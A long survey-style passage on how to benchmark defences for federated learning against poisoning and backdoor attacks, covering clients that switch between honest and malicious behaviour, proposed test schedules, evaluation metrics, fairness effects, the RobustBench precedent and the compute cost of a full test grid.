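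Some tests of reputation systems don't include clients that switch between honest and malicious behavior during training, so they can't show whether a system would detect the switch. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) reports a 50-round simulation in which malicious clients kept reputations of up to about 0.85 in one system when the data were non-IID. But the simulation draws each round's verdict from fixed error rates for honest and malicious clients, so it doesn't test this kind of change.

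*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) includes a threat that changes during training. A client behaves normally during a warm-up phase, then starts to falsify the training loss it reports. The false reports cause sudden spikes, and the server reduces the client's weight for several rounds. However, a client that poisoned its updates while reporting a plausible loss might not cause such spikes.

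### Malicious clients that switch

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy works only if the same clients stay malicious. If different clients could be malicious in each round, their limit would also apply to methods with memory. They suggest registering all participants in advance, which stops an attacker from inventing new identities but not from hacking one registered client after another.

*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) studied clients that switch between honest and malicious behavior only some of the time. It first showed how switching defeats momentum, using an example in which three clients take turns being malicious. With $\beta = 0.99$, each client attacks for about 33 rounds and behaves honestly for the next 67, which is too short for its running average to recover. After the first cycle, that average always contains at least 48% of the full malicious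 push. All three clients therefore send corrupted averages, even though two of them are honest at any moment, and no aggregation rule can extract the honest averages.

Their own method, DynaBRO, reduces noise by having clients compute more within a round. Large batches of gradients in every round would be too expensive, so the server chooses the batch size at random and combines three results:

$$g = g^0 + 2^J\,(g^J - g^{J-1})$$

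Here $g^j$ is the output of a robust rule when each client averages $2^j$ gradients. $J$ is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, up to a limit. The factor $2^J$ makes up for the rarity of large batches. In a run of 10,000 rounds, $g$ has as little bias as if every client averaged about 8,000 gradients per round, but each client computes only about 20 per round on average.

Because DynaBRO doesn't rely on earlier rounds, the set of malicious clients can change between rounds without weakening its guarantee. Changes in the middle of a round are harder to handle, so Dorfman and colleagues added a filter for them. They proved that with this filter, DynaBRO learns almost as fast as it does against fixed attackers if the number of rounds with mid-round changes is at most on the order of $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the total number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, that is on the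 order of 100. The proof assumes IID data and that fewer than half of the clients are malicious.

The DynaBRO experiments covered two kinds of switching. In the first, the set of malicious clients changed at random every $K$ rounds. This test used MNIST with 17 clients, eight of them malicious, and the malicious clients flipped the sign of their updates. DynaBRO's accuracy stayed stable for every $K$ from 5 upwards. Momentum with $\beta = 0.99$ failed at $K = 100$, while momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ still did well at $K = 20$. These results fit the two memory lengths, which are about 100 rounds for $\beta = 0.99$ and ten for $\beta = 0.9$. A longer memory helps catch slower attacks but also retains a client's past behaviour for longer, so no single value of $\beta$ is best for both slow attacks and switching clients.

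In the second test, each of 25 clients could turn malicious at random in any round and stay malicious for a fixed time. Up to 18 could be malicious at once, more than any of the rules can tolerate. DynaBRO clearly beat momentum on CIFAR-10 in the two settings with many malicious clients, but momentum was slightly better in the mildest setting. The number of attackers varied as well as their identity, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of switching as the first one does. Dorfman and colleagues also ran their experiments without the filter, so the results don't show how well the filter works.

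Another way to deal with switching is to give the server information that doesn't come from the clients. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) allows any subset of clients to be malicious in each round, as long as at least one is honest. The server scores every update with its own estimate of the loss and keeps those with the best scores. The limit proved by Karimireddy and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it covers servers that have only what the clients send.

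### Clients that attack only in some rounds

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies malicious clients that each decide every round whether to poison their update or send an honest one. Its defence, also called EnCAgg, needs at least two clients that the server knows to be honest. It reduces all updates to the two dimensions in which they vary most, groups those that lie close together, and uses the known clients to identify the honest group. A small neural network then generates artificial points around the edge of that group, which helps the server include honest updates that lie further out.

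EnCAgg was compared with seven other methods under three attacks. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients under ALIE. FLGuardian is another defence that groups updates.

| Method | No attack | 10% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0 | 37.1 | 16.8 |
| Median | 62.1 | 31.9 | 16.5 |
| Krum | 73.5 | 73.3 | 17.2 |
| FLTrust | 80.6 | 56.5 | 20.2 |
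| FLGuardian | 81.4 | 80.4 | 16.6 |
| EnCAgg | 81.6 | 81.0 | 80.7 |

EnCAgg did much better than the others with 60% malicious clients, but that is little evidence that it handles changing attacks better. Zhang, Yang and colleagues didn't run the same attacks with clients that poison every update, so their results don't show the effect of switching between honest and poisoned updates. Krum and the median don't use information from earlier rounds, so behaving honestly in one round doesn't help a client attack in a later one.

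The malicious fraction is also only the maximum share of clients that can attack in a round. If each of the 12 malicious clients attacked with a probability of one half, six would attack in an average round, and malicious updates would outnumber honest ones in only about one round in 300. A benchmark therefore has to specify how often malicious clients attack as well as how many there are.

EnCAgg also depends on its known clients staying honest. If an attacker took over one of them during training, the server would be comparing updates with a malicious reference. A test in which clients can turn malicious should therefore include the known clients.

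### Honest clients that look suspicious

A defence can also do harm when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues trained models without attackers on a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Models using the median, the geometric median or Krum reached only about 75% accuracy because they learned the two most common digits and ignored the other eight. The data didn't change during training, but these defences could also make a model stop recognising a class that became rare halfway through.

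Some defences reject honest updates by design. FL-Defender ignores the lowest quarter of clients, whether or not any are malicious. Zhang, Yang and colleagues note that methods that always divide updates into two groups and discard the smaller one will discard honest updates in any round without an attack. This matters more when attacks are intermittent, because more rounds have no attack.

Defences with memory can also mistake an honest client for an attacker when the client's data change. If a hospital opens a children's ward, for instance, its next updates may differ from FLDetector's prediction as much as an attacker's would. A server that permanently bans suspicious clients would then lose the hospital's data.

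### Six test schedules

A benchmark could test for these problems with the six schedules below. They combine ideas from the work above, and no single source proposes all six. The rotating-identities schedule follows Dorfman and colleagues. The burst schedule follows *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025), in which malicious clients attack for a fixed number of rounds and then behave honestly again.

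Each run has 100 clients and 1,000 rounds, and every client takes part in every round. Except in the last schedule, 20 clients are malicious at a time, and they use ALIE unless the table lists another attack.

| Schedule | What happens | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same 20 clients attack in every round | Whether small pushes accumulate |
| Burst | The same 20 attack only in rounds 401–500 | How quickly the defence reacts, and whether the model recovers |
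| Delayed start | The same 20 behave for 500 rounds, then attack until the end | Whether earned trust protects an attacker |
| Rotating identities | A new random set of 20 attacks every $K$ rounds, with $K$ = 5, 20 and 100 | Whether the defence judges clients by outdated behaviour |
| Changing attack | The same 20 switch every 250 rounds, from sign flipping to ALIE, Mimic and a backdoor | Whether the defence depends on one kind of attack |
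| Honest drift | Nobody attacks, but 20 clients replace 0.5% of their original data per round with a new mix of labels in rounds 401–600 | How often the defence mistakes change for an attack |

The burst and the delayed start change the number of active attackers, while rotation keeps the number at 20 and changes which clients attack. Rotation also shows a drawback of permanent bans, because a defence that permanently banned every attacker would have excluded about 89 of the 100 clients after ten sets of attackers.

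Some of the schedules need a control run. A model that has trained for 500 rounds may respond to an attack differently from a new one, so comparing the delayed start with the constant attack doesn't isolate the effect of trust. A better control repeats the delayed start from the same saved model but erases the defence's memory at round 500. If the attack then does less damage, the difference is due to the trust the clients had earned.

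A benchmark that tests drift in honest clients' data needs a control run without drift, because some defences reject honest updates even when the data is stable. If a defence rejects 25% of honest updates without drift and 40% with it, the drift accounts for the additional 15 percentage points. The benchmark should also run plain averaging on the same drifting data to measure how much the drift changes accuracy without a defence.

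For backdoor attacks, a benchmark should measure the attack success rate just before the attack starts. Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers had success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any poisoning had begun, because such a trigger can fool even a clean model. Without this measurement, a benchmark could count errors that the poisoning didn't cause as failures of the defence.

The schedules assume that the same clients take part in training repeatedly, as hospitals or banks do. For phones, a benchmark could use the same schedules with random client selection and record which defences can't run.

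Developers could also tune a defence to a public timetable, for example by having it erase its memory at round 500 if the threat changes then. Dorfman and colleagues describe a method, SafeguardSGD, that resets its memory at fixed intervals. It can cope with clients that switch at those points, but a real attacker has no reason to switch then. The benchmark should therefore publish the kinds of schedule but draw the starting rounds at random for each run, using the same draws for every defence.

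## Which numbers should a robustness benchmark report?

A test run produces an accuracy for every round, class and client. A benchmark has to reduce these to a few scores, and the choice of scores can determine which defence ranks first.

### The four usual scores

Most papers report some of the following scores.

| Score | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack, $A_0$ | Share of test inputs the model gets right after training with no attackers | How the defence copes with attackers |
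| Accuracy under attack, $A_1$ | The same share after training with attackers | Which classes and clients suffer |
| Accuracy drop | $A_0 - A_1$ | A defence that was poor to begin with |
| Attack success rate | Share of the attacker's chosen inputs that get the attacker's label | Whether the model still works |

Accuracy under attack can look respectable even when the model is useless. In *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, Raynal and Troncoso (2024) used ten clients to train a model to predict diabetes. Two clients were malicious and tried to replace the model with one whose parameters were all zero. Under each of three defences, including MultiKrum, the error rate settled at 32%, matching the best result in the earlier study whose set-up they copied. But the final models predicted "no diabetes" for everyone, so their 68% accuracy was just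 the proportion of healthy people in the test data. Averaging the accuracy on the two classes would have given 50%, the same as guessing.

The accuracy drop has a different problem. Suppose an attack lowers one defence from 85% to 80% and another from 60% to 59%. The second has the smaller drop, but the first is better with or without the attack. It is more informative to measure both from plain averaging without an attack, and to split the total loss in two:

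$$A_0^{\text{avg}} - A_1^{\text{def}} = \bigl(A_0^{\text{avg}} - A_0^{\text{def}}\bigr) + \bigl(A_0^{\text{def}} - A_1^{\text{def}}\bigr)$$

The first bracket is the loss caused by the defence itself, and the second is the loss the attack still causes. If plain averaging reaches 86%, the first defence loses 1 point by itself and 5 more to the attack, while the second loses 26 points by itself and 1 more to the attack.

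The attack success rate should exclude inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class. With ten equally common classes, including them gives even a clean model a rate of about 10%. The rate can also be high for a broken model that has no backdoor. If the target class is "bird", a model that labels every image "bird" has a success rate of 100%.

This may have happened in BackFed's tests of RLR, a defence that reverses the update for parameters on which clients disagree about the direction. Dao and colleagues report that the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 2.8% of the time over the last 30 rounds of the attack, but 100% of the time in at least one round. RLR's accuracy without an attack was 27.9%, so the model may have collapsed for a while, assigning every image to one class. Reporting ordinary accuracy for the same rounds would help readers tell a collapse from a working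 backdoor.

### Which rounds should count?

A backdoor often conflicts with the model's ordinary task, so its success rate can swing from round to round. Chen and colleagues therefore argue against reporting only the last round. TFLlib averages over the last 10% of rounds and also reports the spread. If $W$ is the set of those rounds and $s_t$ is the success rate in round $t$, the two scores are

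$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t \in W} s_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma_s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t \in W}(s_t - \bar{s})^2}$$

TFLlib calculates the same pair for accuracy on ordinary inputs. For untargeted attacks, it uses the drop in accuracy in each round compared with a normally trained model.

Chen and colleagues' printed formulas have a small error, because they divide each sum by one less than the number of terms. With 100 rounds, they add 11 values and divide by 10, so an attack that always succeeded would score 110%. The code may be correct. Chen and colleagues also call the second score a variance, but its formula takes a square root, so it is a standard deviation.

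The spread distinguishes attacks that have the same average success rate. One attack might succeed 50% of the time in every round, while another alternates between 0% and 100%. Both average 50%, but the first has a spread of 0 points and the second has a spread of 50. A company that releases the final model faces a moderate problem with the first attack, and either no problem or a severe one with the second.

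Dao and colleagues report the attack's highest success rate in any round as well as 30-round averages. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor with a fixed mark had almost the same average with FedAvg and the median, but it peaked at 71% with FedAvg and 91% with the median. The peak matters if a company might release the model after any round. However, it is a poor basis for ranking defences, because the highest of several hundred values depends heavily on chance.

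### What happens after the attack?

BackFed measures durability by the backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack stops in which the success rate stays above 50%. For the same fixed mark, the lifespan was 263 rounds with FedAvg and six with the median. The two rules look equally weak during the attack, but a company that kept training for a week afterwards might have a clean model if it used the median and a backdoored one if it used FedAvg.

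The 50% threshold makes some results misleading. With FedAvg, the edge-case attack had an average success rate of 46.6% near the end of the attack but a lifespan of zero, the same as an attack that never worked. A benchmark could avoid this by reporting the success rate 10, 100 and 300 rounds after the attack. BackFed stops training 300 rounds after the attack, so the many lifespans reported as 299 mean "at least 299".

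For ordinary accuracy, the corresponding score is the time to recover. A benchmark could count the rounds until accuracy comes within one percentage point of the accuracy in a run without the attack and stays there for ten rounds. It needs the attack-free run for comparison because the model would normally have kept improving.

A model's accuracy can recover while the backdoor remains. In BackFed's sentiment task, accuracy fell by more than 3% when the attack began, then gradually returned to normal while the attack continued. The backdoor's success rate stayed above 95%, even during the 200 rounds after the attack ended.

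### Who loses accuracy, and who gets excluded?

Very few papers report results for separate clients, although clients with little data or unusual data are the most likely to get a poor model. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) calls similar performance across clients "performance fairness". If 90 clients have 90% accuracy and ten have 30%, the average is still 84%. Reporting the average for the worst-served tenth of clients would reveal the problem. The accuracy of the single worst client is less reliable, because one mistake changes it by 5 percentage points if that client has only 20 test examples. Accuracy for the worst class is also useful, because an overall average can hide poor results for one class, as the diabetes model shows.

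A defence can also exclude many honest clients with little effect on average accuracy. Dao and colleagues counted the honest updates that six detectors rejected in rounds without malicious clients.

| Detector | Honest updates rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 0.0% | 72.5% |
| FLDetector | 5% | 74.1% |
| RFLBAT | 7.7% | 70.7% |
| DeepSight | 25.6% | 73.7% |
| FLAME | 39.3% | 72.6% |
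| BackdoorIndicator | 99.1% | 61.3% |

MultiKrum's perfect score is unimpressive because BackFed gave it the number of malicious updates to expect. FLAME rejected more than a third of the honest updates, but its accuracy was about the same as MultiKrum's. The table doesn't show whether FLAME's rejections were spread across all clients or fell on the same ones every time. A hospital would be shut out of the model only if its updates were rejected every time, so a benchmark should report rejections by client.

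A benchmark should also describe these errors in plain words. In BackFed, a "false positive" is an honest update that the server rejects, while Raynal and Troncoso use the term for a harmful update that a participant accepts.

Precision, the share of rejected updates that are malicious, is hard to compare between experiments because it depends on the number of attackers. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malicious clients and wrongly rejects 10% of honest ones. With ten malicious clients out of 100, it rejects nine malicious and nine honest clients, so its precision is 50%. With one malicious client out of 100, the same two rates give a precision of about 8%.

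### Computing and communication

The time the server takes to combine updates is easy to measure but often unimportant at small scale. In BackFed, it ranged from 0.33 seconds per round for the median to 0.58 for FoolsGold. The differences between defences could be much larger with thousands of clients, especially for rules such as Krum that compare every pair of updates, so a benchmark should time each defence with several different numbers of clients.

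The number of rounds a defence needs may matter more than how long its aggregation rule takes to run. A model with 20 million parameters takes 80 megabytes at four bytes each, and every chosen client downloads and uploads it once per round. With ten clients per round, 200 rounds require 320 gigabytes of traffic. If a defence needs 300 rounds to reach the same accuracy, it adds 160 gigabytes, even if its aggregation rule takes no time. A fair comparison would therefore give the total traffic, the clients' computing time and the server's storage needed to reach a fixed accuracy.

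### Average or worst case?

Suppose a benchmark tests two defences against three attacks and gets these accuracies.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 80% | 78% | 40% | 66% | 40% |
| Defence B | 65% | 64% | 63% | 64% | 63% |

Defence A has the better average, but defence B has the better worst case. If an attacker knows the defence and can choose freely, the worst case is the right score, because the attacker will choose attack 3 against A. The average suits accidental failures better, which don't depend on the defence, but it should be weighted by how often each failure happens. If the first two are equally common, A is better as long as the third makes up less than about 39% of cases.

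An unweighted average also depends on which attacks the benchmark includes. Adding a near-copy of attack 3 with the same results lowers A's average to 59.5% and hardly changes B's, so B then leads on both scores. Adding a copy doesn't change the worst-case score, but adding a new attack can lower it. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same list of attacks.

A defence can work better against some attacks than others. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* that clipping updates at a fixed limit makes robust rules more resistant to some attacks but can be useless or even harmful in other cases. A benchmark should therefore publish the result for every attack so that readers can calculate the summary they need.

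The malicious fraction raises a similar problem. Here are the worst-case accuracies of two more invented defences.

| Malicious clients | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence C | 85% | 84% | 82% | 30% |
| Defence D | 82% | 80% | 77% | 72% |

In a test at 20% alone, C would lead by five points. The full curve shows that C collapses between 20% and 30%, which matters if the number of attackers is uncertain. Theorists define a rule's breakdown point as the fraction of attackers beyond which it can no longer give any guarantee. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) studies how differences between clients' data affect the breakdown point, so a benchmark should report a separate curve for each degree of heterogeneity.

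### How many runs are enough?

Two runs of the same experiment can give different results because a random seed determines the model's starting parameters, how the data is divided, which clients the server picks and which clients are malicious. Neither Dao and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues state alongside their main results how many times they ran each experiment. The spread in TFLlib measures variation between rounds of one run, so it doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

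Chance matters most when there are few attackers. If one of 100 clients is malicious and the server picks ten per round, the attacker takes part in about 30 of 300 rounds on average, but any number from 20 to 40 would be unsurprising. Chance could explain some of the cases in TFLlib where adding malicious clients made an attack less successful.

FLDetector's results in BackFed also call for caution. Under all five attacks on CIFAR-10, its precision was exactly 40% and it caught exactly 20% of the malicious clients. This would happen if it flagged the same five clients each time, including two of the ten malicious ones. If so, the five attacks provide only one independent result. A detector that picked five of the 100 clients at random would do at least this well about 8% of the time.

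Suppose two defences each have five runs, with the same five seeds.

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence E | 60% | 66% | 62% | 68% | 64% | 64% |
| Defence F | 62% | 67% | 65% | 69% | 67% | 66% |

If we treat the runs as unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for F's 2-point lead is about ±4.3 points, so the lead could be chance. But F did better with every seed, and comparing the runs in pairs by seed narrows the interval to ±1.2 points, which is fairly good evidence that F is better. Sharing seeds between defences therefore gives a more precise comparison from the same number of runs. Five runs may be enough for differences of this size, but a benchmark should add runs until the interval is narrow enough to support the ranking it publishes.

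A worst-case score is better computed by averaging the runs for each attack and then taking the lowest average, because the lowest of many noisy results is usually an unlucky one.

### What tuning budget is fair?

Defences have settings such as clipping limits, and attacks have settings such as strength. Whichever method gets more tuning has an advantage.

Ordinary training settings matter too. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) reviews 15 papers from leading venues and criticises their choice of settings as ad hoc. In the experiments for A3FL, for instance, the honest clients' learning rate drops sharply just as the attack starts. A lower rate makes honest updates smaller, which probably gives the malicious ones more influence. A reader who didn't check the learning-rate schedule might attribute the whole effect to the attack.

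Dao and colleagues mostly keep each defence's original settings. This saves computation and respects the developers' choices, but those settings may suit a different dataset. A fairer rule would give every defence the same number of trials, for example 20 combinations of settings from ranges that its developers declare in advance. Plain averaging and each attack should also get 20 trials. With three attacks, four malicious fractions and five seeds, each defence needs 60 scored runs, so tuning would increase its number of runs by a third.

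The benchmark should then fix the settings and score them with new seeds. If all 20 combinations are equally good and results vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the 20 will score about 5.6 points above average by chance. The developers should also keep the same settings for every attack, since a real server can't retune its defence for an attack it doesn't know about.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

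A robust rule usually discards or shrinks some information from honest clients. If honest updates follow a normal distribution, the median of many updates has about 57% more variance than their average does. A server that uses the median would therefore need about 57% more clients to get an equally precise result, even if none of them is malicious.

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, analyse how robust rules in general reduce accuracy when there are no attackers. They found almost no earlier theory about how such rules behave in that case. They prove tight lower bounds on the harm and find a similar conflict between robustness and the speed of training.

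In practice, how much accuracy a rule loses when there is no attack depends heavily on the experiment. The table shows this loss for four rules, in percentage points relative to plain averaging. The first column comes from tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues on non-IID CIFAR-10, and the second from BackFed, apparently also on CIFAR-10.

| Rule | Shejwalkar and colleagues | BackFed |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 0.0 | 1.5 |
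| Trimmed mean | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Median | 2.4 | 20.7 |
| Krum | 39.7 | 6.6 |

Clipping reduced accuracy without an attack only slightly in both, but the median and Krum ranked in opposite orders, so a single figure for the accuracy a rule loses would be misleading. The loss can evidently be large. The extreme case in BackFed was FoolsGold, whose accuracy without an attack was 10.2%, about what guessing achieves with ten classes.

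Raynal and Troncoso make the stronger claim that robustness and learning conflict in principle. They divide defences into two families and give a different argument for each.

The first family accepts an update if it lies within a distance $\delta$ of some reference, such as the average or the server's own update. Malicious updates inside the limit get through and add up over the rounds. Lowering $\delta$ slows the attacker but also slows honest clients. A server that could accept every good update and reject every bad one would have to know enough about the task to build a good model by itself.

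In an experiment on MNIST with 20 clients, two of them malicious, each client used a form of clipping to limit how far the others could pull its model. With a limit of $\delta = 0.5$, the attack made little progress, but the clients learned nothing in 50 rounds even without it. With $\delta = 5$, they learned quickly without an attack, but the attacker could take almost complete control of their models. Setting the limit automatically from the differences between clients didn't help, because attackers could nearly triple the limit by sending unusual updates.

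In the second family, the evaluator judges an update by how well the updated model performs on the evaluator's own data. The less those data represent the whole task, the more the evaluator can gain from other clients' updates, but the more mistakes it makes in judging them. In a test with ten honest clients, an evaluator with a tenth of the MNIST training data accepted 32% of harmful updates under one defence and 37% under another, where "harmful" meant making the model worse on the full dataset.

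The argument is convincing against perfect robustness, but most users would be satisfied with less. A defence that lets through a third of harmful updates may still prevent most of the damage. FLTrust's results also suggest that a server can recognise many bad updates with about a hundred examples, far fewer than it would need to train a good model on its own. The attack in the MNIST test was also strong, because the malicious clients saw everyone else's updates before sending their own.

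Testing a defence at one setting of $\delta$ shows only one point on the trade-off between accuracy without an attack and accuracy under attack. A benchmark could test each defence at several settings and plot the two accuracies against each other. If one defence's curve lies above another's everywhere, that defence is better for every user. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how likely an attack is.

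### Does robustness cost fairness?

Fairness between groups of people is different from fairness between clients, because one hospital may treat people of every group. A common measure is the equal-opportunity gap:

$$\bigl|\Pr(\hat{y} = 1 \mid a = 0,\, y = 1) - \Pr(\hat{y} = 1 \mid a = 1,\, y = 1)\bigr|$$

Here $y$ is the true answer, $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction and $a$ is the person's group. Suppose a model predicts who has a high income. If it recognises 70% of high-earning men and 50% of high-earning women, the gap is 0.2.

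In *GuardFed*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed an attack on both accuracy and fairness. Some malicious clients send distorted updates, and others swap the group labels in their training data. The table shows results on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, with IID data and 20% malicious clients. The groups are African-Americans and everyone else. FairFed is a fair training method designed for settings without attackers, and GuardFed is the researchers' own defence.

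| Method | Accuracy, no attack | Gap, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Gap, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 65.6% | 0.118 | 55.5% | 0.103 |
| FairFed | 65.4% | 0.081 | 50.0% | 0.000 |
| Median | 65.8% | 0.127 | 65.7% | 0.211 |
| GuardFed | 65.9% | 0.044 | 65.8% | 0.048 |

If a benchmark reported only accuracy, the median would appear to have stopped the attack, although the gap between the groups grew by two-thirds. FairFed would rank first under attack on the gap alone, even though its model was no better than random guessing. Li, Zhou and colleagues therefore count a fairness score on COMPAS only if accuracy is above 60%.

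The evidence that robust rules are unfair even without an attack is weaker. With non-IID data, the gap was 0.152 for FedAvg, 0.194 for the median and 0.200 for FLTrust. But with IID data, FLTrust's gap was smaller than FedAvg's, and some of these differences could be due to chance.

GuardFed's results suggest that a defence can protect both accuracy and fairness, though the results come from its developers. Like FLTrust, GuardFed needs clean data on the server. In these tests, the server held 1% of the original training data, including the group each person belongs to, and generated artificial records from it.

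## What would a shared benchmark need, and why has none become standard?

Researchers who test image classifiers share a benchmark, RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) and *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) both describe as the most widely used in their field. It tests classifiers on adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies them. It is the closest precedent for a federated benchmark, although its attacks alter the inputs to a trained model, whereas poisoning attacks corrupt the training.

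### How image classifiers got a standard test

By about 2020 there were thousands of papers on adversarial examples, and many published defences had failed once somebody attacked them properly. Most papers used an attack called projected gradient descent, which alters an image $x$ in small steps:

$$x_{k+1} = P\bigl(x_k + \eta\,\nabla L(x_k)\bigr)$$

Here $L$ measures the classifier's error, $\nabla L$ is the direction that raises it fastest, $\eta$ is the step size, and $P$ brings the image back within the permitted amount of change. A badly chosen $\eta$ weakens the attack and makes the defence look stronger than it is.

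Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated this choice. Their attack starts with large steps and halves them if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps have raised the error, or if the best result has stopped improving. They combined two versions of it with two existing attacks, including Square Attack, which uses only the classifier's outputs. The combination, AutoAttack, needs no tuning. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers, and in all but two cases accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported. For 13 models, the difference was more than 10%. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

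RobustBench turned AutoAttack into a public leaderboard. In its main test, the attacker may change each colour value of a pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, this lowers the accuracy of an ordinary classifier from 94.8% to 0%, while the best model in 2021 kept 66.6%. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set these rules for new entries:

- A public paper must describe the defence.
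- The developers must give the maintainers the trained model, and the maintainers run AutoAttack themselves. They mark an entry without a model as unverified and may delete it later.
- The classifier must have usable gradients, give the same answer every time, and not solve an optimisation problem for each image. Defences that break these conditions often make standard attacks fail without becoming much more robust.

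Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy any attack has reached. The software also warns when AutoAttack may have overestimated a model's accuracy under attack. Square Attack has less information than the other three attacks, so if it lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after they have finished, they probably didn't work properly. One defence's developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack lowered the figure to 18.5%, and running Square Attack from 30 starting points lowered it to 7.4%.

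Attempts at a standard before RobustBench were less successful. DEEPSEC averaged results over attacks when it should have reported the worst result, and it allowed such large changes to the images that the test made little sense. RobustML collected claims about defences and relied on volunteers to test them, which Croce and colleagues say did not happen often enough. Two contests in 2017 and 2018 had deadlines, so they recorded only the best defences of the time. RobustBench avoided these problems because its maintainers could test a new entry themselves, at any time, in a few hours.

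### Where RobustBench fell short

A defence can pass the standard test without being robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that AutoAttack succeeded at most 52% of the time against one defence on CIFAR-100, while an attack designed for that defence succeeded more than 85% of the time. RobustBench invites such attacks but relies on people to design them.

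The strength of the attack is also disputed. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, built a simple detector that looks for unusual frequencies in an image. AutoAttack and DeepFool each fooled their CIFAR-10 classifier every time. The detector caught all the images altered by AutoAttack but missed 53% of those altered by DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that works. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong at this setting. But neither attack was designed to evade the detector, so the experiment doesn't show that the detector would stop an attacker who knew about it.

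An attack can also be too strong to be informative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares many properties of image classifiers, uses two weaker attacks for its main results because AutoAttack reduced nearly all ordinary models to below 10% accuracy. A federated benchmark would have the same problem if its attack defeated every defence, because the scores could no longer rank them.

Other complaints concern the entries. According to *FastAT Benchmark*, they differ in model size, training budget and use of synthetic images, so a high rank may reflect better resources rather than a better method. *VanillaBench* criticises the lack of ordinary models for comparison, although the early CIFAR-10 leaderboard did list one.

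### What carries over to federated learning

A federated benchmark could adopt the minimum test, the independent re-runs and the public record of stronger attacks almost unchanged. The warning would also be useful. If an attacker who sees only the shared model does more damage than one who sees every honest update, the second attack is probably badly designed or tuned. XFED did far more damage against FoolsGold than the older attacks did, which would have triggered this warning.

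The big difference is computation. RobustBench runs all four attacks on one finished model. Square Attack can test up to 5,000 altered versions of an image in a single evaluation because the classifier returns each prediction immediately. Poisoning acts during training, so the tester has to train a new model for every attack at every strength to measure its effect on the final model.

Chance also affects results more in federated tests. When Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds, accuracy varied by less than 0.02 percentage points, so one run was enough. Their seeds affected only the attack, because the model was already trained. In a federated test, the seed also affects training, and results can differ by several points.

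RobustBench's limit on the attacker is also easier to justify than a limit on the fraction of malicious clients. Changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 usually leaves the picture recognisable, so the correct label stays the same. There is no similar reason to choose 20% malicious clients over 2%.

A federated benchmark would do better to admit defences that use randomness or clean server data, and list them by the kind of server they need, than to ban them. A rule against randomness would exclude every defence that adds noise for privacy, and a rule against clean server data would exclude FLTrust.

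### What would a full grid cost?

Suppose a benchmark tests 10 defences against 8 attacks, with 4 malicious fractions, 3 ways of dividing the data and 5 seeds. That takes

$$10 \times 8 \times 4 \times 3 \times 5 = 4{,}800$$

training runs for a single task. It is about three times the 1,500 or so trials that Li and colleagues ran for Blades. The cost depends mostly on how long a run takes. The table assumes a price of $2 for an hour on one graphics processor (GPU).

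| Time per run | GPU-hours | Time on eight GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 800 | 4 days | $1,600 |
| 1 hour | 4,800 | 25 days | $9,600 |
| 10 hours | 48,000 | 250 days | $96,000 |

A university group could afford the first row easily and the second with some planning. The third would need a sponsor, and a benchmark with four tasks would cost about four times as much.

Adaptive attacks could raise these figures sharply. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack by Fang and colleagues took 97 times as long as normal training on a tiny network. If one of the eight attacks were that slow and the others added no time, the grid would take 13 times as long, and the slow attack would use 93% of the computing time. The slowdown may be smaller for large models, whose ordinary training takes longer, but a benchmark still needs a time limit for each attack.

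Much of the grid is unnecessary, however. If one of the four fractions is 0%, all eight attacks produce the same attack-free run at that fraction. The sample configuration that Li and colleagues print for Blades has the same redundancy. It combines two numbers of malicious clients (0 and 5), two aggregation rules and three attack settings into 12 runs, four of which repeat another run without attackers.

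The benchmark could also screen the attacks first by running all eight with one seed, at the lowest and highest malicious fractions, on all three divisions of the data. For each defence, it would then fully test the two most damaging attacks with five new seeds.

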